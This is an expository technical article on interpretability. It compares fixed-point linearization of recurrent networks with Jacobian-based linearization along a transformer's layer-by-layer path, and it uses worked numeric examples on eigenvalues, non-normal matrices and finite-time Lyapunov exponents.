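# Jacobian Linearization of Transformer Blocks as a Substitute for Fixed-Point Linearization

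## Background: recurrent networks, transformers and linear approximation

Linearization approximates a complicated function near a chosen input with the linear map that fits it best there. Physicists and engineers have long used it to study systems whose equations they can write down but cannot solve. A trained neural network is a similar system, since anyone with the weights can run it, but it is hard to tell from the weights how it reaches its answers. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, linearized recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating an internal state one step at a time. They searched for fixed points, which are states that the network's update leaves unchanged, and used the linear maps around them to work out how each network performed its task.

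Fixed-point linearization is hard to apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, and then stops, so its activations don't settle to a fixed point. Researchers can still linearize each layer around the activations that a real input produces. Fixed points have been used to explain how recurrent networks store and transform information and to predict how they react to a disturbance. The question is which of these things, if any, layer-by-layer linearization can do for transformers.

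### One update rule, applied repeatedly

A recurrent network keeps a state h(t), a list of numbers. At each time step it reads an input x(t) and computes the next state:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

In a simple version, F multiplies the old state by one weight matrix and the input by another, adds the two results, and passes every entry through a squashing function such as tanh. The next step uses the same F with the same weights.

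Fixed points are useful for studying recurrent networks because these networks apply the same update F at every step. If the input is held at a constant value x\*, the state may converge, cycle or wander. A fixed point is a state h\* with F(h\*, x\*) = h\*, and it generally moves if the input is held at a different value. Sussillo and Barak wrote their networks in continuous time, as dx/dt = F(x), where x is the state and F gives its velocity, so their fixed points satisfy F(x\*) = 0. In both conventions, the state does not change at a fixed point.

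### The transformer block

A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector. The vector at each token position is the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers update it in turn. One such layer is a transformer block, and it computes

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

where l counts layers. (The letter x now stands for the network's own state, no longer for an outside input.) The first term carries the old state forward untouched, along a path that engineers call the skip connection. The second term is the block's own contribution, which comes from attention, a feed-forward network and normalization steps that keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last block, the model multiplies the normalized residual stream by a fixed output matrix to get a score for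 every token in its vocabulary.

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, but attention adds to each position a weighted mixture of information from that position and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on the current vectors. The next vector at a later position therefore cannot be computed from the current vector at that position alone, so the state x(l) must be the residual stream at all positions together. For a ten-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, that is 40,960 numbers.

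Some researchers treat depth as time because the block equation resembles a method for simulating motion. Euler's method, the oldest way to simulate a system dx/dt = f(x, t) numerically, adds the step size times f to the current state. A transformer block does this with a step size of one. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) describes the tokens as particles, their vectors as positions and attention as the force between them. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, concede that transformers lack the inherent temporal dynamics of recurrent networks, but still study the residual stream as an evolving system.

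The analogy is imperfect because each layer applies a different function f_l, which makes the system non-autonomous. The system also runs for only 6 to about 100 steps, according to Farid. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) distinguish this path through the layers from a second path, also called dynamics, that the newest token's vector takes as the model generates successive tokens. Along the second path, the whole model is the update rule and its weights stay the same, so it resembles a recurrent network more closely. The studies that linearize transformer blocks follow the path through the layers.

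### The Jacobian and the constant term

Take any smooth function F, a state a and a small displacement d. The first-order Taylor expansion is

F(a + d) ≈ F(a) + J d

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output i changes with input j. The state a is the base point, and a different base point generally gives a different J. The approximation error shrinks faster than d does.

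A simple example of linear approximation is the one-variable function F(h) = h². Its Jacobian at h is the single number 2h, so the linear approximation around the base point 3 is F(3 + d) ≈ 9 + 6d. For d = 0.1, this gives 9.6, while the exact value is 9.61.

When F is used as an update rule, a state that starts at distance d from the base point 3 is about 6 + 6d away from it after one step, because F moves the base point from 3 to 9. A rule of this form, linear plus a constant shift, is affine. When d is small, the constant 6 is much larger than the linear part 6d, and the state has left the region where the slope is close to 6. At the fixed point 1, the constant cancels because F leaves the base point where it is. F(1 + d) ≈ 1 + 2d, so the distance grows from d to about 2d after one step and 4d after two, and the same Jacobian applies for as long as the state stays close. Smith, Linderman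 and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, write out this cancellation for the full recurrent update, where a second Jacobian, taken with respect to the input, adds the effect of changes in x(t).

By Sussillo and Barak's test, a linearization is useful where the term J d is larger than both the constant term and the dropped second-order term. Around a fixed point the constant is zero, so some neighbourhood always passes the test. Around a slow point, a state that the update rule moves only slightly, the constant is small but not zero. The usable region is then a ring, where d is large enough for J d to exceed the constant and small enough for J d to exceed the second-order term.

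There is also a theoretical reason to prefer fixed points. The textbook *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem for systems that run in continuous time under one unchanging rule. Near any state that is not a fixed point, a suitable change of coordinates turns the motion into parallel straight lines at constant speed. Up to a change of coordinates, the motion therefore looks the same near all such states, and the book places the interesting behaviour near the fixed points.

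The constant also disappears when we study the gap between two runs. If each step squares its input, a run that starts at 3 passes through 9 to 81. A nearby run that starts at 3 + d passes, to first order, through 9 + 6d to 81 + 108d. Subtracting the first run removes the constant, so the gap goes from d to 6d to 108d. The multipliers are 6 and then 18 because each step is linearized at a different point. This is trajectory linearization. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) gives the general form as v(n+1) = M(n) v(n), where v is a tiny perturbation and M(n) is the Jacobian at the nth state of the path. For a transformer, M at layer l is I + A_l, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection and A_l is the Jacobian of f_l at the activations the input produced.

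This option needs no search and exists for every input, but it provides narrower information. The number 108 measures how much a small change at the start has grown by the end. It doesn't explain why the first run ended at 81.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Applying the matrix k times scales that direction by the eigenvalue to the power k, so eigenvalues govern the long-run effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly. Singular values describe the effect of a single application. In two dimensions, the matrix maps the circle of unit vectors to an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which one application can stretch a vector.

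The matrix M with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.25) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.25, so repeated application eventually shrinks every vector toward zero. Its singular values are about 4.04 and 0.03. Applying M repeatedly to the vector (0, 1), which has length 1, gives vectors of length 4.01, 3.00, 1.75, 0.94 and 0.48. The length quadruples before it decays because M adds 4 times the second coordinate to the first before the second coordinate has decayed. The eigenvectors of M, (1, 0) and (16, −1), point in almost the same direction, and a matrix whose eigenvectors are not orthogonal is non-normal. Replacing the 4 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, but the singular values become 0.5 and 0.25 and every vector shrinks from the first step.

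Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, give a continuous-time version with adjustable amplification. Their system has eigenvalues −1 and −2, which guarantee decay, and a coupling α from the second coordinate to the first. When the system starts at (0, 1), the first coordinate rises to a peak of α/4 and then decays. The eigenvalues are the same whether α is 0 or 1,000, so they do not determine the height of the peak.

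Singular values also fail to distinguish some matrices. A quarter-turn rotation and the identity matrix both have singular values of 1, but the rotation has eigenvalues i and −i, while the identity's are all 1.

The skip connection adds the identity to A_l, which raises every eigenvalue by exactly 1 but doesn't change singular values by a fixed amount. In one dimension, A = 2 and A = −2 both have singular value 2, but adding 1 gives 3 and −1, whose singular values are 3 and 1. A transformer applies each layer's matrix once and then applies a different one, so an eigenvalue is no longer simply a long-run growth factor.

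### Four objects that papers call "linear"

Four different matrices go by similar names in work on transformers. A fitted map is the matrix that best predicts a layer's output from its input over many inputs, usually by least squares. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted such maps between successive layers and found a near-perfect match, which dropped significantly once they subtracted the skip connection. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports fits for the feed-forward parts of GPT-2 that range from 0.22 in one block to 0.996 in another, where 1 is perfect. The true Jacobian is the J of the Taylor expansion at one input, with nothing held fixed. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed it at every layer of three language models. The detached Jacobian comes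 from differentiating while treating the attention weights, normalization factors and activation gates as constants. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that multiplying this matrix by the input it came from reproduces the model's output almost exactly. The averaged Jacobian is the mean of true Jacobians over many texts and token positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool that uses this average to read words from intermediate activations.

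All four can differ even for a function of one number. Swish, an activation function in several open-weight models, multiplies x by a gate, sigmoid(x), that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The example here uses the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with 2 as the base point when a single base point is needed.

| Object | Calculation for Swish | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | least-squares line through the outputs at 1, 2 and 3 | 1.063 |
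| True Jacobian | derivative at 2 | 1.091 |
| Detached Jacobian | gate held at its value for input 2 | 0.881 |
| Averaged Jacobian | mean of the derivatives at 1, 2 and 3 | 1.036 |

At an input of 2, the detached slope times the input gives 1.762, which is the output of Swish. The true derivative times 2 gives 2.182, which is wrong because it omits the constant term of the Taylor expansion. At an input of 2.1, Swish returns 1.871. The full Taylor expansion around 2 also gives 1.871, while the detached slope gives 1.850. The detached Jacobian therefore reproduces the output at the input where it was computed, while the true Jacobian approximates how the output changes near that input.

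The fitted and averaged slopes depend on the inputs used to compute them. When the inputs change from 1, 2 and 3 to −2, 0 and 2, both slopes fall to exactly 0.5, although Swish and the two slopes at input 2 stay the same.

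## What fixed-point linearization achieved in recurrent networks

Sussillo and Barak begin by looking for states where a trained network barely moves. For an update F and an input held at x, the quantity

q(h) = |h − F(h, x)|²

is the squared distance that one update moves the state h. It is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point, so the search becomes an ordinary minimization problem in which the state varies and the weights stay as they are. The procedure has four steps:

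1. Run the network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Take a random sample of those states and, from each one, adjust h to make q smaller.
3. Keep the end points where q is zero to numerical precision as fixed points, and those where q is below a chosen cutoff as slow points.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each of these points, and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

The search starts from states the network visits because q can have many minima, and a minimum far from those states is not useful for explaining how the network performs the task.

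### A network with one unit

The update h → tanh(1.2h) has fixed points at 0 and near ±0.659. Its slope at h is 1.2(1 − tanh²(1.2h)), which is 1.2 at zero and about 0.68 at the other two points. A state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.119, 0.142 and 0.169, growing by a factor of just under 1.2 per step, and levels off at 0.659. A state that starts at 0.7 is 0.041 above the fixed point, and the gap shrinks to 0.027 and then 0.018. Zero is therefore unstable and ±0.659 are stable.

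Running this network leads to one of the stable points but never to zero, because states near zero move away from it. Minimizing q can find zero: starting from 0.3, small gradient descent steps on q reach 0, whereas running the network takes the state to 0.659. In a network with many units, the points that only minimization can find include saddles, which attract states along most directions and repel them along a few.

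Adding a constant input of 0.06 changes the update to tanh(1.2h + 0.06) and creates a slow point. The unstable point and the negative stable point merge and vanish, leaving only the fixed point near 0.74. At h = −0.411, however, one update moves the state by only 0.003. A run that starts at −1 spends dozens of steps near −0.411 before it climbs to 0.74. A list of true fixed points would omit this slow point, even though the run spends most of its time near it.

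Each eigenvalue λ of a Jacobian corresponds to a memory length τ = 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps a disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its size or, if |λ| > 1, to grow by a factor of about 2.7. An eigenvalue of 0.68 gives 2.6 steps, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 gives about 1,000. In the continuous-time notation of Sussillo and Barak, a disturbance decays if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grows if it is positive, and the imaginary part gives the frequency of oscillation.

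The search can miss fixed points, because where each run of the minimization ends depends on where it starts. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find every fixed point for one class of networks. If each of N units is either off or linear, the state space divides into 2^N regions, and the network is exactly linear inside each. Finding all fixed points then means solving one linear system per region. If the recurrent weight matrix has low rank, the states can reach far fewer regions. With 100 units and rank 2, there are at most 5,051 small systems to solve, instead of about 10^30. For other networks, a fixed-point analysis covers only the points that the search finds.

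### Three tasks with known answers

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on tasks simple enough that they could judge its explanations. In one, a 1,000-unit network received brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three input lines and had to output the sign of the latest pulse on each line, which requires eight memory states. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

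The saddles lay between the memories, which suggested that the network passes near a saddle when it switches memories. Sussillo and Barak tested this with smaller versions of the pulse that flips one of the bits. As the pulse grew through intermediate sizes, the state came closer to the saddle, and above some size it went on to the new memory.

A 200-unit network that generated sine waves was a harder case because its state circled a fixed point at a distance and never settled. A constant input specified one of 51 frequencies, and each input value gave the network a different fixed point. Each point had two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of the corresponding pair of eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency. The linear approximation worked at that distance because, on all 51 paths, the linear term of the Taylor expansion was at least twice as large as the quadratic term.

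The last network had 100 units and output the average of the two most recent pulses, which could take any value, so it had to remember two continuous numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with two eigenvalues near zero at each. Only two points on the sheet were true fixed points. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with linear systems from 2,000 slow points, using the system from the nearest point at each moment. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into the older slot.

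### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied fixed-point linearization to networks trained on real text. They trained a plain recurrent network and three gated ones (the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate network) to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The three datasets were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each of the twelve combinations of network type and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on validation data.

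The search found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network with the input set to zero. In the paper's main example, the LSTM trained on Yelp, these points lay along a single curve. The states that the network visited across 1,000 test reviews stayed close to that curve, and two or three directions accounted for about 90% of their variance. Neuroscientists call such a row of fixed points a line attractor. A state anywhere on the line stays there until an input moves it along the line, so its position can store a running total.

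The eigenvalues showed how long the total lasts. Nearly all were well below one in size, but the slowest mode had a memory length of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, a mode with a memory length of 1,000 words keeps 84% of the first word's contribution, and one with a memory length of 100 words keeps 17%.

The eigenvectors showed what the network adds to the total. For each eigenvalue, the left eigenvector measures how much of an input enters that mode, and the right eigenvector is the direction in which the network stores it. The two differ because the Jacobians are non-normal. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0.5) has an eigenvalue of 1, with left eigenvector (1, 4) and right eigenvector (1, 0). Applying the matrix repeatedly to the input (0, 1) gives (2, 0.5), (3, 0.25) and (3.5, 0.125),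 approaching (4, 0), so an input that lies only on the second coordinate ends up stored on the first.

In the sentiment networks, positive and negative words had projections of opposite sign on the left eigenvector of the slowest mode, and neutral words had projections near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the line, which was aligned with the weights that produce the final answer. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. They found the same arrangement in nearly all the networks. One exception was a plain network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

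The accuracy figures fit the counting account. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one learned weight per word and ignores word order, scored 88.53% on IMDB, above all four recurrent networks. On Yelp, however, it scored 93.37%, about 2.5 points below the GRU's 95.84%.

Linearizing around the nearest fixed point approximated a single step well, with an error of about 10% in the LSTM's predicted next state. The errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearized LSTM classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so a linear system could do the task nearly as well. The linearization identified how the network did the task but was not accurate enough to replace it.

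### How "not" changes the next word

Counting positive and negative words doesn't distinguish "not bad" from "bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the test reviews, which lowered the accuracy of their best GRU by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model. They then looked for the processing that the line attractor didn't explain.

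A first test used an artificial language with words valued from −2 to +2, an intensifier that doubled the value of the next word, and a negator that flipped the sign of the next four. Networks trained on it again formed a line attractor. The intensifier pushed the state off the line for one step and the negator for four, matching the number of words each modified.

Away from the line the state is no longer near a fixed point, so the usual linearization doesn't apply. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used the state just after the modifying word, h_mod, as the base point and expanded only in the input:

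h(t) − F(h_mod, 0) ≈ J_inp x(t)

Here J_inp is the Jacobian with respect to the input, computed at h_mod. Subtracting what the network would do with no input removes the constant term, as in trajectory linearization. The formula covers only the effect of the next word over one step.

For each of the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data, they measured how much J_inp changed after that word. Most words changed it very little. The large changes came from words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and from less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". One plane accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the states after these words. The state then returned gradually to the line, with mean memory lengths of 2.6 words along one direction of the plane and 4.3 along the other. While the state was off the line after "not", positive words raised the prediction less or lowered it, and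 negative words had a more positive effect than usual.

Two kinds of test supported this account. When the pair removed the state's component in that plane at every step, the network stopped handling context but still added up the words. Removing it only from the network's starting state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, whereas removing a random plane did not lower it. They also added the mechanism to the bag-of-words model, using modifying words whose influence fades over the following words and similar effects for the start and end of a review. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%.

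### Comparing networks by their fixed points

If networks trained separately on one task end up with the same arrangement of fixed points, that arrangement can count as an explanation of how such networks do the task. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a paper on neural computation, reports earlier findings of this kind, in which networks with widely different weights shared the same layout of fixed points. The evidence is less uniform for language tasks. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained networks to sort spoken-style requests into seven intents, such as finding a film. They found a limited number of stable points, but the number of stable points and saddles depended on network type and size.

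Eigenvalues can also serve as a score for comparing networks. Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, used them to study schizophrenia. From brain scans, they placed each person's cortical regions on a scale from sensory areas to areas for abstract thought, and found that the scale was narrower on average in patients. They then trained five recurrent networks for each of 92 people on working-memory tasks, while pushing the weights toward a connection pattern derived from that person's scale.

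For each of the two delays in a task, Abulikemu and colleagues searched for about 1,000 slow points, kept the 100 slowest and averaged their largest eigenvalues. Networks based on a wider scale had smaller averages, with rank correlations of −0.42 and −0.38 for the two delays. They interpreted this as more stable memory. The correlation is across simulated networks trained on the tasks, not on the patients' brain activity, so it supports a hypothesis about schizophrenia but does not test it in patients.

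### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

The Hartman–Grobman theorem is the usual mathematical justification for fixed-point linearization. It applies to a smooth system near a hyperbolic fixed point, and a discrete update must also be invertible near that point. Under these conditions, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates turns the system into its linearization in some neighbourhood of the point, so states that approach or leave the point in one system do the same in the other. For a discrete update, as *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) explains, hyperbolic means that no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has magnitude 1. In continuous time, it means that no eigenvalue has a real part of zero.

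When the linearization at a fixed point has an eigenvalue of 1, it doesn't determine whether nearby states along that eigenvector approach the fixed point or move away. For example, the updates tanh(h) and sinh(h) both have a fixed point at zero with slope 1, so they share a linearization that leaves a state at 0.5 unchanged. Under tanh, the state actually moves toward zero, to 0.462 and then 0.432, while under sinh it moves away, to 0.521 and then 0.545.

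This matters because memory depends on eigenvalues close to 1. A perfect line attractor has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it hasn't seemed to cause much trouble in practice.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't justify everything researchers infer from the eigenvalues. It doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood, and the equivalence it establishes doesn't preserve rates. For example, the updates h → 0.5h and h → 0.1h are equivalent in this sense, because replacing h with h^3.32 (keeping the sign) turns the first into the second, but a disturbance lasts over three times as long in the first. Estimates such as a memory length of 1,000 words or the frequency of a sine wave therefore depend on the Taylor approximation, and on checks such as comparing the linear and quadratic terms or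 simulating the network.

### Inputs that keep changing

A fixed point is defined for one constant input, but a network reading text gets a new input at every step. There are two simple ways around this. Sussillo and Barak included the input in the update when it was constant and left it out when it came in brief pulses. They mentioned analyzing time-varying inputs as a possible extension. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero and treated each word as a brief push to the network's state.

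Smith and colleagues list three weaknesses of the standard approach. It needs a separate search after training, it doesn't specify which fixed point to use for a given state, and its errors grow when the linear systems run forward on their own. Their answer is the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system. It has its own state a(t), and a second, small network E looks at that state and chooses the next base point, e = E(a(t−1)). The state then follows the linear update

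a(t) − e = J_rec (a(t−1) − e) + J_inp (u(t) − u\*)

where J_rec and J_inp are the recurrent network's Jacobians at e with respect to its state and its input u, and u\* is a reference input, usually zero.

The recurrent network, the linear system and E are trained together. The training loss is a weighted sum of both systems' task errors, a penalty if e is not a fixed point of the recurrent network, and a penalty if a(t) differs from the recurrent network's state. In the paper's version of the three-bit memory task, the weights were 100 for the fixed-point penalty, 10 for the state penalty, and 3 and 1 for the two task errors.

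On that task, the linear system ran forward through whole 25-step trials with much less error than the standard method, even though Smith and colleagues reset the standard method to the true state at every step. In a second task, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals, and a constant input indicated which. The system learned a separate line of base points for each signal, with one eigenvalue of 1 and the others corresponding to quickly decaying modes. In a third test, the team modelled recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey reaching through a maze. The linear system had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every time step of every trial, so a single linear map described the movement.

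However, this training can change the network. On the memory task, an ordinary GRU had stable points for the eight memories and saddles between them, while the co-trained one had points with eigenvalues close to 1 and no such saddles. The same change occurred when co-training started from the ordinary GRU's weights. On the other two tasks, the solution stayed much the same. Smith and colleagues see a possible benefit in steering networks toward solutions that linear systems describe well, but someone who wants to explain a particular trained network may end up explaining a different one.

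*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier that makes 50 internal updates, or ticks, on each image. Its memory changes at every tick, so Hannagan left the trained network unchanged, held the memory at its value for one tick, and iterated the update. This converged to a fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. The largest eigenvalue at these fixed points had a median magnitude of 0.15, so the frozen system is strongly attracting. It is also strongly non-normal, with a median largest singular value of 3.2.

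The real network makes only one update before the memory changes and the fixed point moves. Its state was on average 5.9 away from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one, so it lagged one tick behind. The eigenvalues predicted how much of the gap to the fixed point the state closes in one update, but not where the fixed point moves next. The Jacobian of a single tick also did not explain patterns that run over many ticks. Hannagan tested whether the chain through which one Jacobian amplifies activity sets the order in which neurons peak, and found a rank correlation of −0.08. He attributes the weak correlation to the Jacobian changing at every tick.

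### Four jobs for a substitute

A transformer, whose layers all have different weights, gives none of these methods a repeated update to start from. A linearization that replaces them has four jobs to do:

1. Give a base point whose approximation is valid over the region where states stay. For a base point that is not fixed, someone has to measure how far the state can move before the approximation fails.
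2. Give one map that the network applies repeatedly. An eigenvalue of 0.999 means a memory of 1,000 steps only if the same matrix acts at each of those steps.
3. Cover many inputs with few base points. About 500 points served for every review the LSTM read. A new linearization for every input could be more accurate and still leave a reader with as many matrices as there are inputs.
4. Make predictions that simulation or intervention confirms. A good fit to the network's states is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of what happens when someone shrinks a pulse or removes a direction from the state.

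## Theory: what changes when every step has different weights

A researcher can run Sussillo and Barak's search on a single transformer block. The block leaves a state x unchanged wherever its contribution f_l(x) is zero, so minimizing the squared length of f_l(x) finds the block's fixed points. These points are of little use because the state passes through the block only once, and the next block has different weights.

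Two blocks that act on a single number can have different fixed points. If the first adds 0.5(1 − x) to its input x, its fixed point is 1. If the second adds 0.5(3 − x), its fixed point is 3. A state that starts at 1 stays at 1 through the first block, and the second moves it to 2. For a state to stay fixed through all of Llama 3.1 8B, it would need to satisfy f_l(x) = 0 in each of the 32 layers. For a ten-token prompt, that is about 1.3 million equations in 40,960 unknowns, which generally have no solution.

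Even if all layers shared a fixed point, the state would have few steps to approach it. If the slowest eigenvalue were 0.99, the state would close just over a quarter of the gap along the corresponding eigenvector in 32 steps.

Settling to a fixed point would also lose information about the prompt. A recurrent network receives its input during the run, whereas a transformer receives the whole prompt as its starting state. If every starting state ended at the same point, the output would not depend on the prompt. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proved a related result for networks that apply one block repeatedly and receive the input only at the start. When the state converges to an attracting fixed point, the effect of a small input change shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions. The input can then only determine which of countably many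 end points the state reaches.

In non-autonomous systems, a pullback attractor takes the place of an ordinary attractor. It consists of the states that a run would occupy now if it had started arbitrarily long ago. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) applies this concept to recurrent networks with changing inputs. For the update h(n+1) = 0.5h(n) + u(n), the pullback attractor is the moving point u(n−1) + 0.5u(n−2) + 0.25u(n−3) + …, regardless of the starting state. A transformer has a first layer, so a run through it cannot start arbitrarily far back.

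### The deviation equation

Linearizing around the path that the network actually takes avoids these problems. Pick a prompt and record its activations x(0), x(1), …, x(L), where L is the number of layers. Start a second run at x(0) + d(0), and write d(l) for the gap between the runs at layer l. The second run obeys the block equation too:

x(l+1) + d(l+1) = x(l) + d(l) + f_l(x(l) + d(l))

Subtracting x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l)) and expanding f_l around x(l) gives

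d(l+1) = J_l d(l) + terms of second order in d(l)

where J_l = I + A_l is the Jacobian of the whole block at x(l). The constant term cancels, as in any trajectory linearization.

Without the second-order terms, this is an ordinary linear system whose matrix changes from step to step. The prompt determines the path, and the path determines every J_l before anyone chooses a perturbation. The sum of two solutions is therefore again a solution, and d = 0 stays at 0, so the reference path serves as a fixed point for the gap. After L layers,

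d(L) ≈ P d(0), with P = J_(L−1) … J_1 J_0

By the chain rule, P is exactly the Jacobian of the full pass. The approximation comes in only when d(0) has a finite size.

That error can build up with depth. In the earlier example, where each step squares its input, the run from 3 reaches 6,561 after three steps. For a second run from 3.1, the linear system predicts gaps from the first run of 0.6, 10.8 and 1,750 after each step, and the true gaps are 0.61, 11.35 and 1,968. The predicted gap is too small by 1.6% after one step, 4.9% after two and 11% after three.

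### What the gap leaves out

Around a fixed point h\*, the state is h\* + d. Since h\* never changes, d contains everything the network stores or computes. In the sentiment networks, for example, d held the running total of positive and negative words.

In a transformer, the reference path x(l) already includes the model's processing of the prompt, so by the last layer it contains the model's answer. The perturbation d describes only how the activations of a slightly different run would differ from x(l).

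If each block in a stack adds a constant vector b_l, every Jacobian J_l is the identity matrix, so the gap between two runs never changes. The output is the input plus the sum of the b_l, which can be any vector. Two such stacks whose constants have different sums therefore have identical Jacobians at every layer but give different outputs for the same input.

Adding an offset c_l = x(l+1) − J_l x(l) to each step restores the missing part, giving x(l+1) = J_l x(l) + c_l. This reproduces the path exactly, but only because c_l was computed from that path, and both J_l and c_l change with the prompt. If two similar prompts have close enough activations, the deviation equation can help explain why their answers differ, but not how the model produced either answer.

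### Why the eigenvalues of single layers mislead

Two layers that each shrink vectors when repeated can amplify them when alternated. Let A be the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and B the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so repeating either one eventually shrinks every vector toward zero.

Applying B and A alternately to (1, 0), starting with B, gives (0.5, 2), (4.25, 1), (2.125, 9) and (19.06, 4.5). The vector grows almost twentyfold in four steps. The product AB has rows (4.25, 1) and (1, 0.25), and its eigenvalues are about 4.49 and 0.014.

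The growth comes from alternating the two matrices. A adds twice the second coordinate to the first, and B adds twice the first to the second. When A acts alone, its amplification eventually stops because nothing adds to the second coordinate. In the alternating stack, B adds to it at every other step.

Josić and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, give a general way to make a vector grow without limit using matrices whose eigenvalues are all below one in size. Some of these matrices still lengthen vectors inside a certain wedge of directions, so the vector can keep growing if each new matrix is chosen so that its wedge contains the current vector. This requires non-normal matrices, because a normal matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than the size of its largest eigenvalue. In atmospheric science, Farrell and Ioannou (1996) similarly concluded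 in *Generalized stability theory part II* that non-normality can sustain otherwise temporary growth in a system that changes over time.

Whether solutions grow also depends on how fast the matrix changes. Josić and Rosenbaum explain a classic continuous-time example by Vinograd, in which the matrix has eigenvalues −1 and −10 at every moment, yet some solutions grow like e^(2t). The example rotates a fixed non-normal matrix at 6 radians per unit of time. By their theorem, rotating it in the same direction at any speed between about 0.9 and 11.1 radians per unit of time produces growth, while slower or faster rotation does not, although the eigenvalues are the same at every speed.

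Eigenvalues can also suggest instability where there is none. The diagonal matrices with entries (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2) each double one coordinate, but applying both multiplies every vector by 0.2.

### Singular values of the product and finite-time Lyapunov exponents

The product P of all the layer Jacobians determines how a tiny perturbation changes over the whole pass. The largest singular value of P is the greatest factor by which the pass can stretch such a perturbation. The matching singular vectors give the direction of that perturbation at the first layer and of its effect at the last. Farrell and Ioannou (1999) write in *Perturbation Growth and Structure in Time Dependent Flows* that, for weather-like systems, the singular value decomposition yields a complete set of perturbations, ordered by how much they grow over the chosen interval.

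Dividing by depth turns these factors into rates. If σ_i(P) is the ith singular value of P, the finite-time Lyapunov exponents are

λ_i = (1/L) ln σ_i(P)

A positive exponent means growth and a negative one means decay. An ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this rate as the number of steps goes to infinity. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a transformer has finitely many layers and so has no such limit.

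The difference is large at realistic depths. This table compares a stack that uses A in every layer with one that alternates B and A.

| Layers | A throughout: largest singular value | Exponent | B and A alternating: largest singular value | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.03 | 0.35 | 4.49 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.125 | −0.26 | 405 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.00000003 | −0.54 | 27 billion | 0.75 |

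When every layer uses A, the exponent approaches ln 0.5 = −0.69, as the eigenvalue predicts. It is still positive after two layers, and after 32 layers it has reached only −0.54.

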